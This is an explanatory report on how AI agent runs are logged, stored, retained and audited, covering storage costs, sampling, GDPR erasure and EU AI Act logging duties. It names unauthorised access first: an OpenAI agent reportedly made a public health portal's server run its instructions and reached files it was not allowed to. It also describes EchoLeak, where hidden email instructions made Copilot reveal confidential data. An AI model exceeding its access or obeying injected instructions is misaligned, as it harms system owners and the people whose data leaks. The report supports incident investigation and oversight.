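Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public notices describe what happened, but an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences to work out why Copilot obeyed. The recommendations draw on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, but Ezell and colleagues haven't tested them in an investigation that had all these records.

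### The cost of storage

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens. A log stores each addition once, for a total of 400,000 tokens. If the framework instead saves a full copy of the growing state after every step, the total is 2,000 × (200 × 201)/2 = 40.2 million tokens.

The sizes below assume four bytes per token, which is roughly right for English text.

| What the framework stores | Tokens | Size |
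|---|---|---|
| A log with each addition once | 400,000 | 1.6 MB |
| A full copy after every step | 40.2 million | 161 MB |
| A full copy after every 20th step | 2.2 million | 8.8 MB |
| Only the changes at each step | About 400,000 | 1.6 MB |
| One overwritten copy, compacted to at most 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | 0.4 MB |

Saving state thus takes much more space than logging unless the framework overwrites old copies or stores only the differences. Storing differences takes about as much space as the log. To use less, the framework has to discard part of the history, since even the latest copy alone contains 400,000 tokens if it keeps every message.

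A company with 10,000 such runs a day would accumulate about 3 terabytes of logs in six months, which fits on one hard drive. Full copies would take almost 300 terabytes. Many real runs are smaller (the median OpenHands conversation is 380 kilobytes), but screenshots can make a run much larger.

Companies still find logs expensive, because they also pay to collect, index and search them. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* describes a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering and aggregation. Spending on logging tools averaged close to $2.5 million a year, and two thirds of respondents said the cost of their approach had outgrown its value.

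Dynatrace benefits if companies become dissatisfied with their current tools. The survey also covers logs of every kind, so it doesn't show how many agent records companies discard. But the organisational problem that Help Net Security describes probably applies to agents too. The teams that delete logs are often responsible for spending, while the people who need the logs after a breach are on other teams.

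A company can reduce the cost without losing the main evidence. It can index only recent records for fast search, move older ones to cheaper storage, and delete checkpoints that it no longer needs for recovery. It can also keep short entries for years, even if it can't afford to keep full content, such as every retrieved web page, for that long. Agent Flight Recorder used 512 bytes per event, so if each of the 200 steps produced one event, the entries would take up about 100 kilobytes.

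### Why sampling fails an audit

Another way to save money is to sample, recording some runs or entries and discarding the rest. This works well for measuring performance. If agents handle a million requests a month and 5% fail, a random 1% sample of 10,000 requests is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

An auditor usually asks about one particular run, and a 1% sample of runs has a 99% chance of missing it. Sampling individual entries can be even worse, because the auditor needs several together. To establish that the refund agent violated policy C, the auditor needs the refused request and both payments. If the framework keeps each entry independently with probability p, the chance of having all three is p³, which is 12.5% when it keeps half of all entries and 0.1% when it keeps a tenth.

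Sampling also makes it impossible to confirm a claim about every run, such as the claim that all payments over 100 euros had approval. A sample may miss rare problems. If five runs in a million go badly wrong, a 1% sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

Some tracing tools wait until a run finishes, then keep it if it produced an error or took unusually long. This is better for debugging, but it works only for problems that someone anticipated. In the refund run, both payments succeeded and the case closed normally, so such a tool would keep the run only if its rules treated a refusal as an error.

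A company can still save money by reviewing a random sample of runs, as the provider does in Gans and Holden's model. Reading transcripts is expensive, at roughly $300 each in the Hugging Face investigation, while storing them costs very little. If the company records every run, it can later review the ones it skipped.

### Personal data and the right to erasure

Privacy is a harder problem, because a bigger budget doesn't solve it. A full log records whatever passes through the agent, including customers' names and addresses, the contents of their emails, and sometimes a password or an access key. The model's reasoning may repeat any of this. An attacker who copies the log gets data from many systems at once.

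The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many situations, with exceptions such as when a company needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The EU's AI Act doesn't remove this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the act.

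This conflicts with an append-only log, from which nobody is supposed to delete anything. In a hash chain, deleting an old entry also makes the integrity check fail. There are three partial remedies.

**Redaction** removes sensitive data before the framework writes a log entry, as OpenHands does with passwords and access keys. This prevents the data from leaking through the log, but it also means investigators can't recover it from there later. Automatic redaction can also miss personal details in free text.

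A company can preserve more by replacing each customer's email address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. Each customer has the same code in every entry, so an auditor can see that both payments of 90 euros went to one person. An ordinary hash, which uses no key, is less safe because anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for a match.

**Separate storage**, as in Agent Flight Recorder, keeps the customer's message outside the log and only a hash of it in the log, so deleting the message doesn't break the chain. But if the content is short or predictable, someone can recover it by hashing guesses until one matches. For a birth date, a century has only about 36,500 possibilities. The program should therefore combine the data with a random value before hashing it, and delete that value together with the data.

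**Deleting an encryption key** can make data unreadable without changing the log. The framework encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, and once the shop destroys that key, nobody can read the encrypted copies, including those in old backups. This fails if someone has copied the key, or if a tracing service or the model provider has the same text unencrypted. Before relying on this method, a company should also settle whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure.

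Suppose the refund customer asks for erasure and the shop destroys the key to the messages. If the log still contains the price of the order, the refused request and the two payments, an auditor can still determine whether the agent followed all three policies. But the auditor can no longer read what the agent told the customer, so a complaint about a misleading message would be hard to resolve. The shop should check for open disputes before it destroys a key, because it can't recover the messages afterward. It may also have to remove the remaining entries, since an order number can identify a person too.

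### How late an incident can surface

According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in May 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. These terms may have changed since. OpenAI currently keeps stored responses for 30 days by default.

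Thirty days can be far too short. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI told the government that the model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the portal's public reporting interface, without a private account or password.

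Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on news reports and OpenAI's own account, gives the later dates. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and test runs because of the Hugging Face intrusion. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by email on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 96 days after the access.

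The table shows whether a record from 18 June would still have existed on these dates if a company had deleted its records automatically:

| Retention period | Record expires | Discovery in mid-August | Notice on 10 September | First questions on 22 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18 July | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 90 days | 16 September | Available | Available | Gone |
| Six months | 18 December | Available | Available | Available |

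OpenAI evidently kept the records it needed to find the access, and the 30-day default applies to customers' data, not to OpenAI's own training runs. But a customer whose agent did the same thing could have lost the evidence before anyone knew to investigate. The target of an attack can lose evidence the same way. Australian systems didn't detect the access, so nobody there had a reason to save server logs from June until September.

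OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. If OpenAI's records are incomplete, the review could have missed such access. Services Australia could check the statement against its own server logs, if they still exist and show which files the server sent.

A retention period therefore has to be long enough for someone to discover the incident, for the affected parties to then find out, and for them to ask for the records. In the Medicare case, these steps took about eight weeks, almost four weeks, and twelve days, respectively. One case can't show how long incidents usually take to surface, but it's a good reason not to choose 30 days.

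Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They would keep logs longer from the start if the agent helps people with financial decisions, can buy things with their accounts, or works with weapons-related material. Extending the period works only if the company can quickly stop automatic deletion, including at its model provider and tracing service.

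For the refund agent, a shop might use a schedule like this:

| Record | How long to keep it | Who normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts, refusals, approvals, and versions of the model and software | As long as a customer can bring a claim | Auditors |
| Messages, retrieved pages, exact context and reasoning | Six months, or longer in a dispute | Investigators with a stated reason |
| Full checkpoints | Until the run has finished and the payments match the service's records | Engineers |
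| Detailed timings | A few weeks, for a sample of runs | Engineers |

These periods are examples, and the shop would have to check them against data protection and accounting law. Under this schedule, if a customer complains after a year that the agent lied, the shop can prove what it paid but not what the agent wrote.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some systems connected with products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only handles refunds for a shop would probably belong to neither group.

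Three articles contain the main duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and offer it under their own name | The system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
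| 26(6) | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep those logs for the same minimum period |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists three purposes for the logs. They have to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial unplanned modification, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation.

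Providers and deployers have to keep logs only if the logs are under their control, according to the text of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu for providers and the European Commission's *Article 26* for deployers. The deployer may therefore have no logs to keep if an agent runs entirely on the provider's servers, and the provider may have none if it runs on the deployer's computers. A company that relies on a third party, such as a model provider that deletes conversations after 30 days, should arrange to export the conversations. Otherwise, the only detailed record could disappear without the agent's provider or deployer ever having controlled it.

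The six months are a minimum, but other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The rule doesn't give companies permission to log every personal detail. Article 12 requires logging events relevant to the three purposes, and a company can often record these without the full text of every message.

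None of these duties applies yet. The act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time. The amendments didn't change the wording of the logging duties.

If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the system is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers new units of an unchanged older design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agent developers often replace the underlying model or rewrite the framework, and it may be unclear which of these changes is significant.

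The European Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some products if another EU law on those products gives at least equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

The EU's AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power covers the systems the Office supervises, which are mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. An order can't restore what the company has already deleted. The Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, but a company that keeps its logs only for the minimum period may have no logs of it left after six months.

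### Whether checkpoints alone would be enough

Article 12 requires a recording of "events (logs)" but doesn't prescribe a format, so a provider might argue that its framework's checkpoints are enough. The table tests this argument for three kinds of record:

| Requirement | One overwritten state | A checkpoint after each step | A log that includes refused calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
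| Events over the system's lifetime | No | Only events that leave a trace in the state | Yes |
| Identifying risky situations | Rarely | Partly, since blocked and repeated attempts may be missing | Yes, for the recorded actions |
| Monitoring the system in use | Poorly | Yes, if the state includes inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Keeping the record for six months | Only the latest values survive | Yes, if nobody prunes the history | Yes |

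A single overwritten state would almost certainly fail. A series of checkpoints has a better chance, especially for a simple system that takes one input and returns one output. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, recommends logging each use of the model, with related details, and connects this log to all three purposes. Engineers can use the log to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detect gradual changes in the data, and monitor the system's operation. Checkpoints that contain every input and output could support much of this.

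Keeping only checkpoints would be risky for an agent, because they can miss blocked attempts. For example, if the framework stops a recruitment agent from rejecting an applicant without the required review, that attempt could reveal a risk. The provider could add a list of blocked attempts to the state, but that list would be an event log.

Article 12 is more specific about one group of systems, those for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Their logs have to include at least:

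- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

A checkpoint's creation time might help with the first item. The checkpoint would contain the other three only if the developer had included them in the state.

Authorities may interpret Article 12 generously or strictly, and they have no experience enforcing it yet. Complying with it also doesn't guarantee that a log is good enough for an investigation. The article doesn't mention tamper-evidence. It also doesn't explicitly require agents to record approvals or the exact context behind an action, so a company could comply and still be unable to show why its agent acted.

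### Who may see the records

Several companies may each hold part of the record of one run. The agent's developer is in the best position to build the logging, because it decides which inputs, tool calls, results and rejected plans the framework can capture. The deployer knows how sensitive the data is and should restrict access accordingly. If several agents work together, the company that coordinates them has to make sure an investigator can follow a task from one agent's log to the next.

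Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer information that only users have, such as the permissions and accounts they gave the agent, their browser settings, and the software on their computer. A list of the agent's actions would also help users, who could notice an unwanted payment the same day without having to approve each step in advance.

They propose different levels of access:

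1. An incident report contains redacted logs, the exact versions of the model and system, non-sensitive settings, and basic information about the tools. For public documentation, it links to archived copies from the time of the incident.
2. Investigators who ask for more can see complete logs, the history of changes to the system, and details of how the agent used each tool.
3. After a severe incident, investigators may also get access to the framework's code and to the model itself, on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection.

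In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI provided much of the second level by letting outsiders read raw reasoning at its offices. The third level was impossible for the main model because OpenAI had deactivated that model.

Restricting access protects customers and trade secrets, but it also lets fewer people check the conclusions. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may not have enough technical expertise, and that no secure, shared system exists for exchanging sensitive incident data. They suggest publishing part of the data or regular reports on trends, so that the public can learn from investigations that are closed to it.

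They also point out that companies are unsure how detailed records would affect their legal liability. Thorough logs may give a company's opponents evidence for a lawsuit, while a company that keeps very little can claim that nothing proves a violation. A legal minimum reduces the advantage of keeping little, but the EU's minimum covers only high-risk systems, and no company has to meet it before December 2027.
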